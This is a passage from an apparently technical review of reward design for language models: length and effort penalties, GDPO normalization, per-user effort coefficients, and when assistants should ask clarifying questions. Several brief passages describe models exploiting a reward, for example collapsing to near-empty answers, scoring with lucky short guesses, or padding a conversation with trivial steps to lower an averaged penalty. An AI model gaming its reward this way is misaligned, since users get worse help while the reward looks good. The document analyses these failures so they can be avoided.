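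The budget sweep also shows that counting effort can change which model ranks first. The original model is the most accurate, but if one percentage point is subtracted for every 1,000 tokens, it scores 45.9 and falls to fourth out of five, while the model trained with a budget of 2,000 scores 47.8. The original stays first only if the deduction is less than about 0.3 points per 1,000 tokens. Ranking by accuracy alone would therefore put the original first, even though many users should prefer another model.

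### A collapse that the final scores conceal

Both models that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested collapsed under the plain linear cost and later recovered. LACONIC's clipped cost prevents this collapse.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 550 tokens, accuracy during training dropped from about 40% to 8%, and answers averaged fewer than 10 tokens. By step 350, the model had recovered to 37.2% on the test sets with an average of 576 tokens, almost the same as with the clipped cost. Comparing only the finished models would suggest that the choice of cost made no difference, but stopping training during the drop would have left a useless model.

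DeepScaleR recovered less completely. With a budget of 1,500, the linear cost gave 47.4% and 3,281 tokens, against 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the clipped cost. The run that had once produced the shortest answers finished with much longer ones. The multiplier may have caused this, since extremely short answers would have driven it towards zero. A small change in the cost formula thus affected training far more than a tenfold change in the step size.

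### Single points for the competing methods

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared LACONIC with other ways of shortening answers. L1 trains a model to meet a target length, either exactly or as a maximum. ThinkPrune shortens reasoning over several rounds. The gated reward is the one by Arora and Zanette, with a fixed coefficient. These are the results for DeepScaleR:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
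|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| L1, exact target | 44.56 | 3,904 |
| L1, maximum | 45.42 | 2,231 |
| Gated reward | 47.19 | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.28 | 2,462 |

LACONIC was more accurate and used fewer tokens than every other method except the maximum-length version of L1, which used slightly fewer tokens. With a budget of 1,500, LACONIC beat that version on both measures too. This was possible only because LACONIC appears at four budgets, while each competing method appears at a single setting, even though the gated reward has a coefficient that moves it along a trade-off curve.

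The single points still allow a limited comparison. If the gated reward gains accuracy only by using more tokens, then at 2,462 tokens it would score no higher than the 47.19% it reached at 3,277, and LACONIC would be at least three points ahead. But this assumption may not hold, because changing the coefficient can also affect training stability. LACONIC's lead over ThinkPrune is only 0.6 points, which another ThinkPrune setting or a second training run could plausibly erase. Full curves for each method would resolve both comparisons.

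Much of the shortening also does not come from the multiplier. Ordinary GRPO, with the same training limit of about 4,000 tokens and no length penalty, cut the average length from 5,176 tokens to 3,484, about 60% of LACONIC's total reduction. LACONIC cut another 1,000 tokens while recovering most of the accuracy that GRPO had lost.

The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. LACONIC scored 44.6% with 2,914 tokens, the gated reward 43.6% with 4,382, and GRPO 44.5% with 4,892. On Qwen3-8B, LACONIC used 46% fewer tokens than GRPO but was less accurate, scoring 52.2% compared with 55.0%. DeepScaleR was also tested on science, law-school reasoning and general knowledge, for which it was not specifically trained. It scored 31.7% with 1,196 tokens when trained with LACONIC, and 32.3% with 2,125 tokens when trained with GRPO.

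### When changing a weight has little effect

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues identified another reason a coefficient may not have the intended effect. GRPO usually adds all the rewards for an attempt before normalizing, so different outcomes can produce the same training signal.

Suppose each group contains two attempts, and an attempt can earn one point for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. In the first group, one attempt earns both points and the other earns none, so the totals are 2 and 0. In the second group, one attempt earns only the length point and the other earns none, so the totals are 1 and 0. Normalization gives both groups the same advantages, +1 and −1, so training reinforces a short, correct answer no more than a short but incorrect one.

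Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately:

1. For each kind of reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, the correct, short answer now has an advantage of +2 and the merely short one +1.

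GDPO can give the same advantage to attempts that earn different rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three attempts, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. They say that GDPO produces nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards are opposites and cancel, so every advantage is zero. This makes sense, since equal weights imply that the two outcomes are equally good.

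Normalizing the rewards separately also restores some of the coefficient's effect. Suppose a group has four correct answers, one of them over the length limit, and staying within the limit earns a reward of *w*. Under GRPO, *w* cancels, and the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three shorter answers and −1.73 for the longest. Under GDPO, the correctness advantage is zero and the length advantage is *w* times those numbers. If *w* is 0.25, the advantages before the batch step are +0.14 and −0.43. The batch step rescales all groups together, so length still counts for less than correctness does in other groups.

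### Four weights, with and without a gate

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether a lower weight on length gives correctness more priority. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics for 500 steps with 16 attempts per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned a further *w* points. In half of the runs, only correct answers could earn the length reward, which makes it a success gate. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on five test sets, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model scored 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over the limit.

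| Weight on length | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.8% / 0.2% | 68.3% / 10.7% | 70.4% / 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% / 1.0% | 68.7% / 0.5% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 70.4% / 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% / 0.9% | 68.6% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 17.1% | 70.8% / 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% / 2.1% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 70.6% / 20.2% | 71.2% / 13.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight had almost no effect under either method. The share of overlong answers rose noticeably only at a weight of 0.25, and it was still about 2% or less. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that this is because writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, so the model learns to be short first, whatever the weight. In a related run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

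The model complied with the limit almost completely at every weight, even where longer reasoning would have helped, so this insensitivity is not a sign of robustness. Accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% after GRPO training with a weight of 1 and no gate. At that weight, a wrong answer within the limit receives the same reward as a correct answer over it.

With the gate, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, and changing the weight starts to have the intended effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 under GRPO nearly doubled the share of overlong answers and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Under GDPO, the response was in the expected direction, but most of the change came between 1 and 0.75. On the AIME problems, GDPO with the gate scored 57.7% at a weight of 1, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. At a weight of 0.25, accuracy was the same, but 32.8%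 of answers were over the limit.

The same imbalance could easily arise in conversations. If an assistant gets a bonus for asking at most two questions, it can earn the bonus every time by asking none, which is much easier than completing the task. Lowering the bonus might then have little effect until it is very small. Giving the bonus only in successful conversations would remove the reward for guessing wrong instead of asking.

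### Removing the division and adding a third reward

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also make a coefficient affect what the model learns. This worked for Arora and Zanette but failed in an experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the required format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format in 76% of test answers, GDPO in 81%, and GRPO without the division in none. This may be because, without the division, differences in the correctness reward can be up to six times as large as differences in the format reward, which could easily leave the format reward with little influence. A developer who removes the division therefore has to check the range of every reward as well as its weight.

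Adding another objective can also change the effect of an existing weight. In a coding experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for passing tests and, if its code passed them all, for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then added a reward for code that ran without errors. With the GRPO training algorithm, the average share of overlong answers across four test sets rose from 12.3% to 15.5%. With GDPO, the average stayed at 12.1%, although the share rose on some sets and fell on others. A designer who adds a term for the user's stated preferences to an assistant's reward might similarly have to recheck the effort penalty.

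### Averaging the cost or adding it up

The effect of a coefficient also depends on how the cost is calculated over a long task. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose low, medium or high reasoning effort for another model, the agent, which handled retail and airline requests from a simulated customer. The small model made this choice after every customer message and tool result.

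Yang and colleagues gave 5 points for success and subtracted a penalty only from successful attempts. Each step had a penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the effort level, and they subtracted the average over all steps. In a second version, they subtracted the sum, with smaller penalties of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12.

On airline tasks, the small model initially chose high effort for more than half of the steps. This share fell to about 15% with the averaged penalty and 30% with the summed penalty. The use of medium effort, which suited these tasks best, increased with the averaged penalty and eventually declined with the summed one. In the final test, the version trained with the averaged penalty used 133,000 reasoning tokens and the version trained with the summed penalty used 157,000. Their success rates were 42.0% and 41.3%, a negligible difference on 50 tasks. Using medium effort at every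 step would have matched the 42.0% success rate with 98,000 tokens.

The comparison changes both the penalties and the method of combining them, so it can't isolate the effect of either. A weaker penalty does not by itself explain the difference, because in a 12-step task, switching one step from high to low effort reduces the averaged penalty by 0.07 points and the summed penalty by 0.10. A likelier explanation is that the sum also depends on the number of steps. Two attempts with the same mix of effort levels can have different totals if one takes longer, and this variation may make it harder to learn which level to choose.

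Developers often want to reduce the number of steps in a conversation too, but a penalty averaged over steps can reward adding unnecessary ones. Suppose an attempt has two high-effort steps and eight low-effort ones. Adding five unnecessary low-effort steps lowers the averaged penalty from 0.36 to 0.31, but raises the summed penalty from 0.40 to 0.50. The agent did not exploit this on the airline tasks, where the average number of steps fell from 12.3 to 11.5 during reinforcement learning. If an assistant's reward averaged user effort over turns, the assistant could likewise offset a demanding question by adding several trivial exchanges.

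## Whether the coefficient should differ by user or task

With a single penalty coefficient, the assistant may still spend eight minutes on one request and one minute on another, because extra time helps more with some requests than with others. So developers need a better reason than a difference in how long requests take to set different coefficients for different users or tasks.

### Why difficulty is not a reason

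Suppose a developer sets the penalty at 0.05 per minute for coding requests and 0.15 for writing requests. The assistant will then use an extra minute on a coding request if it raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points, but won't use one on a writing request that would raise it by 14. Moving that minute from coding to writing would gain 8 points without changing the total time. Similar gains remain until the last minute adds about the same amount in every conversation, which a common coefficient achieves. A common coefficient therefore produces the most successes if all the conversations share one time budget.

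Spending more time on a hard request is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough. If two more minutes would raise that chance from 20% to 50%, the assistant will take them at any coefficient below 0.15 per minute. If they would raise it only to 24%, the coefficient has to be below 0.02. PALU restores a question's full token allowance whenever the model falls below its success floor, so hard questions get a larger allowance whether or not the extra tokens help.

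This argument treats every success as equally valuable and every minute as equally costly. Those assumptions often fail.

### Stakes and the value of time

If a finished task is worth *V* dollars to a user and a minute of her time is worth *v* dollars, the right coefficient is *v/V*. It rises with the value of her time and falls with the value of the task. If her time is worth a dollar a minute, the coefficient should be 0.05 for a $20 task and 0.20 for a $5 task.

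This comparison uses two users with these coefficients and the three strategies from the earlier example, in which A answers at once, B asks a little and C asks a lot. The last column uses the average of the two coefficients.

| Strategy | Patient user, w = 0.05 | Hurried user, w = 0.20 | Average, w = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% success, 1 minute | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| B: 65% success, 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
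| C: 90% success, 5 minutes | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.275 |

C is best for the patient user and A for the hurried one. Training on the average coefficient selects A for everyone. The hurried user loses nothing, while the patient user gets 0.45 instead of 0.65. She values a success at 20 minutes, so the loss of 0.20 is worth four minutes of her time.

The average depends on the unit. A success is worth 20 minutes to one user and 5 minutes to the other, or 12.5 minutes on average, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.08. At 0.08 the best strategy is C, and now the hurried user loses. If the users differ because one task matters more, their minutes are comparable and 0.08 is the better compromise. The better coefficient is 0.125 if the tasks matter equally but one user's time is worth more, because their successes are then comparable.

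With separate coefficients, the patient user gets C and the hurried user gets A. Conversations average three minutes and 70% succeed. Both averages would be the same if the assistant chose between A and C by tossing a coin, so a developer who monitors only those averages would see no difference. But the average value to the two users is 0.475 with separate coefficients and 0.325 with the coin.

### Coefficients as an input to the model

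Training a separate assistant for every coefficient would be expensive. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead trained one model that takes the coefficients as input in its prompt. Sun and colleagues had also put user preferences in the prompt, but in words rather than numbers.

The assistant in this experiment receives a question that may have several meanings. It can answer one of them, give an answer for each, or ask the user which one she means. Covering several meanings saves a turn but makes the reply longer, which is a nuisance on a small screen or when a voice reads it aloud. The reward therefore has two penalties:

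R = accuracy − w₁ × questions asked − w₂ × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. The penalty per question, w₁, is 0, 2 or 20 points, and the penalty per word, w₂, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points, which makes nine combinations. Using twelve extra words to cover a second meaning loses 1.2 points at the lowest w₂ and 60 at the highest.

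The training loop has four steps:

1. Run many conversations about each query with a simulated user who has one of its meanings in mind. Draw the two coefficients at random and put them in the assistant's prompt.
2. Discard conversations that ended in a very inaccurate answer or in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's reply.
3. For each query and pair of coefficients, find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's meanings.
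4. For each meaning, keep the best conversation that followed this sequence, and fine-tune the assistant on its own turns.

Berant and colleagues ran the loop three times. The third step protects against lucky guesses, which score well because they are short and happen to be right. When they replaced this step with keeping the best individual conversations, the average reward on ambiguous trivia questions after one round was −11.5, compared with 2.0 for the original method. The third step also compares average rewards directly, so the size of a coefficient always affects the comparison, whereas GRPO's normalization can cancel that effect. The second step may weaken the protection against lucky guesses, because discarding wrong guesses before the comparison could make guessing look better than it is.

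The experiments used two sets of questions. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It provided 1,776 training examples and 382 test examples. PACIFIC contains questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see, and it provided 3,744 training examples and 640 test examples. Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, played both the assistant and the user, and the assistant could ask the user at most one question.

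The table shows the average reward over all nine combinations.

| Method | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, unambiguous | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Untrained, told to reason about the coefficients | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers only | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
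| Trained with varying coefficients | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best actions chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

On PACIFIC, the trained model beat the better of the first two strategies by nearly 9 points on both kinds of question. On unambiguous AmbigQA questions, fine-tuning on direct answers did almost as well, so most of the improvement there came from better answers and had little to do with the coefficients.

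The trained model responded to the coefficients in the right direction. The next table shows the share of conversations in which it asked a clarifying question at each per-question penalty, and the share of its answers that covered several meanings at each per-word penalty.

| Model and test set | Questions at 0 / 2 / 20 points | Several meanings at 0.1 / 0.7 / 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained, AmbigQA | 55% / 43% / 18% | 29% / 15% / 9% |
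| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted, AmbigQA | 24% / 34% / 50% | 24% / 22% / 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted, AmbigQA | 34% / 30% / 22% | 67% / 65% / 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained, PACIFIC | 35% / 29% / 12% | 30% / 25% / 13% |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained, PACIFIC | 6% / 5% / 3% | 16% / 15% / 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model given only the written instructions, asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Putting a coefficient in the prompt therefore works only if the model has been trained to use it.

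Even when asking carried no penalty, the trained Gemma 2 9B asked in only about half of its AmbigQA conversations. This is reasonable because forcing the untrained model to ask lowered its accuracy on unambiguous questions from 35.6 to 31.9. The trained model also asked more often about ambiguous PACIFIC questions (43%) than unambiguous ones (21%), although the coefficients were the same. A single coefficient can produce different behaviour on different requests, as the efficiency argument requires.

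The model adjusted to the penalties less accurately on individual queries. Berant and colleagues raised the penalty per question from 0 to 20 and looked at the cases where the best strategy changed. The model made the correct change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. For the penalty per word, it did so in only 9% and 14%. They attribute the difference to the training data, which had better examples of clarifying questions than of answers covering several meanings.

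They also tested the model with coefficients it had not seen in training. Its rates of asking and of covering several meanings changed smoothly, staying between the rates at the neighbouring trained values. This supports using intermediate values, but not values far outside the trained range.

The experiment shows that one model can serve users with different coefficients, at least in short simulated conversations. It doesn't show how much those users would lose under a common coefficient, because Berant and colleagues did not train a model with fixed coefficients for comparison. They also gave the assistant the right coefficients and left finding them to future work.

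### Limits that users state

Many users can say what they are willing to do, though few could say how many points of accuracy they would give up to avoid a question. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot called MICoBot that turns statements about what users are willing to do into constraints. If a user says, "You bring the scissors and I'll open the package," MICoBot considers only plans that divide those steps that way. If no plan satisfies all the user's requests, it drops the latest request and explains what it can't do.

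MICoBot chooses the remaining plan with the lowest total score. Each step the robot performs adds its expected time, including time lost to failures. Each step the person performs adds 10 × (her expected time)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that she agrees to help, as estimated by a language model from the conversation so far. If a step takes her 12 seconds, it adds 150 when *p* is 0.8 and 480 when *p* is 0.25. A robot that needs 200 seconds for the same step would ask her in the first case and try it alone in the second. The coefficient on human effort, 10, is the same for everyone, but the limits and the estimate of willingness are individual.

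Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot controlled by a language model alone, on tasks such as assembling a toy car. MICoBot completed 78% of the tasks and the other robot 28%. MICoBot took an average of 94 seconds of participants' effort, compared with 23 for the other robot, but 78% of participants still preferred it. The study doesn't isolate the value of stated limits, because MICoBot also had a much better estimate of which steps the robot could perform. In simulation, success fell from 64% to 58% when only the robot could start an exchange, a difference of five trials out of 80. MICoBot plans its strategy and does not learn it from a reward, so its results don't show that reinforcement learning would teach an assistant to respect stated limits.

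### Attention that several tasks share

The burden of a question can also vary for the same user from one minute to the next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models a person who supervises several AI agents at once, each with its own task and one missing piece of information. In every period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Every task eventually succeeds, so the aim is to minimize the total cost of delay to each task, searching, notifying the person, and her time to answer.

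Their main negative result is that no ranking of questions based on each task alone is always optimal. Suppose that the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the information it needs. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the expected total cost is 6.100 when she answers A first and 6.135 when she answers B first. Adding task C, which is less urgent still and can get its information only from her, makes B first the better order, with a cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650 for A first. The agent on task A can search while she answers B, and if it succeeds, she is free to help with C.

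Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair of tasks that depend on the same person. When neither task can progress without her, this penalty is the smaller of the two tasks' delay costs per period, multiplied by the average number of periods between the times she is available. If she is available half the time and the delay costs are 4 and 1, the penalty is 1 × 2 = 2. A fixed penalty per question does not account for tasks that depend on the same person.

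In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy with these charges came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It saved 1.1% on average compared with a similar policy that ignored the other tasks, and 17.4% in the most favourable case. With 48 tasks, the average saving rose to 12.1%. Accounting for shared attention therefore matters much more for a user with dozens of agents than for one with a few.

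Counting questions can also be misleading. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search before asking, and the person ends up answering half the time. If the agent also has unrelated work, it should ask at once because it can work while it waits, and the person then answers 75% of the time. A stronger penalty on questions would discourage this better use of the agent's time.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out simulated purchasing tasks, with the policies deciding when to search and ask. When searches were costly, charging for shared attention reduced costs by an average of 11.2% if the person was available a quarter of the time, and made no difference if the person was always available. The 11.2% figure is rough because there were only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27.2%, although the model had predicted a similar reduction of 9.4%. The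 policies used known probabilities throughout and did not learn from a reward.

### Effort settings in products

Current products let customers vary effort without changing models. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 lists six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". A separate setting controls how detailed the reply is. OpenAI offers five effort levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the default for both models is "medium". Anthropic describes the effort setting for its Claude models as a way to trade thoroughness against token use with a single model.

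People who use the Claude app can also choose the effort level themselves. Anthropic tells them that higher effort takes longer and makes them reach their usage limits sooner. Because they bear some of the burden of higher effort, they have a reason to choose a level that suits the task.

These settings mainly govern the model's own tokens and the length of its replies. They don't set a penalty for using the user's time, and low effort may even take more of it if she has to correct a hasty answer. OpenAI advises developers to specify in the prompt which ambiguities GPT-5.6 should ask about.

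The effort levels have names instead of stated coefficients, so customers have to find the right one by trial. OpenAI recommends comparing neighbouring levels on representative tasks, which amounts to searching for a coefficient after training. For a feature that lets the model call tools from code, it also in effect advises customers to apply a success floor, by counting lower resource use as an improvement only if the response still passes their tests.

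### When the assistant misjudges the user

If a user doesn't choose a setting, the assistant has to infer one, and it will sometimes be wrong. In the two-user example, separate coefficients give an average value of 0.475 when the assistant always recognizes the user. Treating the patient user as hurried loses 0.20, and the opposite mistake loses 0.40. Using strategy A for everyone gives 0.375, so if both mistakes are equally common, separate coefficients are better as long as the assistant misjudges fewer than a third of users.

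An assistant can do better by accounting for its uncertainty. If it thinks a user is patient with probability *q*, the expected coefficient is 0.05q + 0.20(1 − q). This falls below 0.10, the point below which C is the best strategy, only if *q* is above two thirds. The assistant should therefore give a quick answer unless it has fairly good evidence that the user is willing to spend longer. If its probabilities are accurate, this rule does at least as well on average as any single coefficient used for everyone.

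The evidence on inferring users' willingness to help is mixed. In six of the sessions with real users, Yu and colleagues compared MICoBot's estimates of willingness with the share of requests that the user had accepted so far. The average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the estimate lowered success in simulation only from 63.75% to 62.5%, so the estimate may not have mattered much. It also rose when a user said "thank you", which made the robot more inclined to ask that user for help. An assistant that infers patience from politeness would similarly ask more of polite people, who may be as busy as anyone else.

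Errors can also be small on average but large in individual cases. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy an availability figure that was too low by 0.2, its average cost was still within 0.74% of the optimum, but the cost for one set of tasks was 10.3% higher than necessary. Ignoring the other tasks gave better results at that level of error. A setting that the user can see and change helps guard against such mistakes.

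### Users who cannot foresee the cost of a skipped question

A user may ask for no questions without realizing that one answer would prevent an hour of repairs. This is a stronger objection to limits than to coefficients, because setting a limit requires the user to judge how many questions will be worthwhile, which she often can't know in advance. For a coefficient, she needs to know only how much the task and her time are worth. A limit of zero rules out a question that would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, but even at a penalty of 0.20, an assistant that estimates the benefit correctly will ask it.

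If the user states a limit, the assistant can explain the consequences and let them reconsider. When one participant told the robot MICoBot to open a package with scissors, it replied that it couldn't but offered to bring the scissors, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. Across the study, participants accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests for help at first and 86% after negotiation. This is encouraging, but it was easy to see that an unopened package would stop the task, and a wrong assumption hidden in software is much harder to notice.

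Users can also misjudge the stakes, in which case even a coefficient gives the assistant the wrong trade-off. It is therefore sensible to exempt some questions from the user's setting. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, for example, did not count identity checks towards their question budgets. OpenAI recommends that developers require confirmation before purchases and destructive actions. It also warns that a general instruction to be brief can make replies too brief, and suggests listing what a short answer must still include.

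### Unequal service

In the two-user example, the patient user's tasks succeed 90% of the time and the hurried user's 50%. If both users knew roughly what results to expect when they chose their settings, the difference is hard to call unfair, since each gets the strategy she prefers. A common coefficient would favor the hurried user, because it would give the patient user a service that suits only the hurried one.

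The objection is stronger when someone other than the user chooses the coefficient. A provider that infers a high coefficient from short messages may give worse service to people who find typing difficult or are writing in a second language. A provider might also describe its own wish to save tokens as the user's preference for speed. The case for different coefficients is that users' time and stakes differ. This doesn't justify varying the penalty for the provider's token costs, since a token costs about the same whoever receives it.

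A developer can limit the inequality with a success floor for each group of users. In the example, a floor of 60% would rule out A. If the assistant must use one strategy for all hurried users, it would then have to use B, and the value those users place on their conversations would fall from 0.30 to 0.05. A floor therefore makes sense if the developer doubts that the coefficient reflects what users want, but it harms users if the coefficient does reflect that.

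Outcomes can differ widely between users even when the coefficients are the same. In simulation, MICoBot completed 19 of 20 tasks with people who were always willing to help and 4 of 20 with people whose willingness was set to zero. A developer would notice such a gap only by reporting success and effort separately for different kinds of user.

### Rare settings

An assistant trained for many coefficients has fewer training conversations for each. Berant and colleagues ran 192 conversations for each meaning of a query, or about 21 for each of the nine combinations of coefficients. On AmbigQA, they discarded two thirds of the first round's conversations for inaccurate answers, leaving about seven of every 21 for comparing up to four sequences of actions. Ultes and colleagues' dialogue policy, which also took the weights as an input, gave misleading results on one of its six search tasks.

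Extreme users can be harder to learn from even when they are common. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to train a policy with simulated people who ranged from never to always willing to help. After thousands of iterations, the policy had earned no reward, probably because refusals kept interrupting the task and the reward came only when all five steps were complete. Another policy trained only with fully willing people completed all 20 tests with such people and none of the 20 with people who were never willing to help.

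Rare coefficients are easier to handle than rare behaviour, because the developer can draw extreme values as often as necessary. The developer can also reuse conversations. Changing the coefficients doesn't change a transcript's accuracy or its number of questions and words, so a program can calculate the reward under all nine combinations without rerunning the conversation. Berant and colleagues grouped conversations by the coefficients in the prompt and did not try reusing them. With GRPO, all the attempts in a group would need the same coefficients, since otherwise an attempt could score above the others merely because its coefficients were lower.
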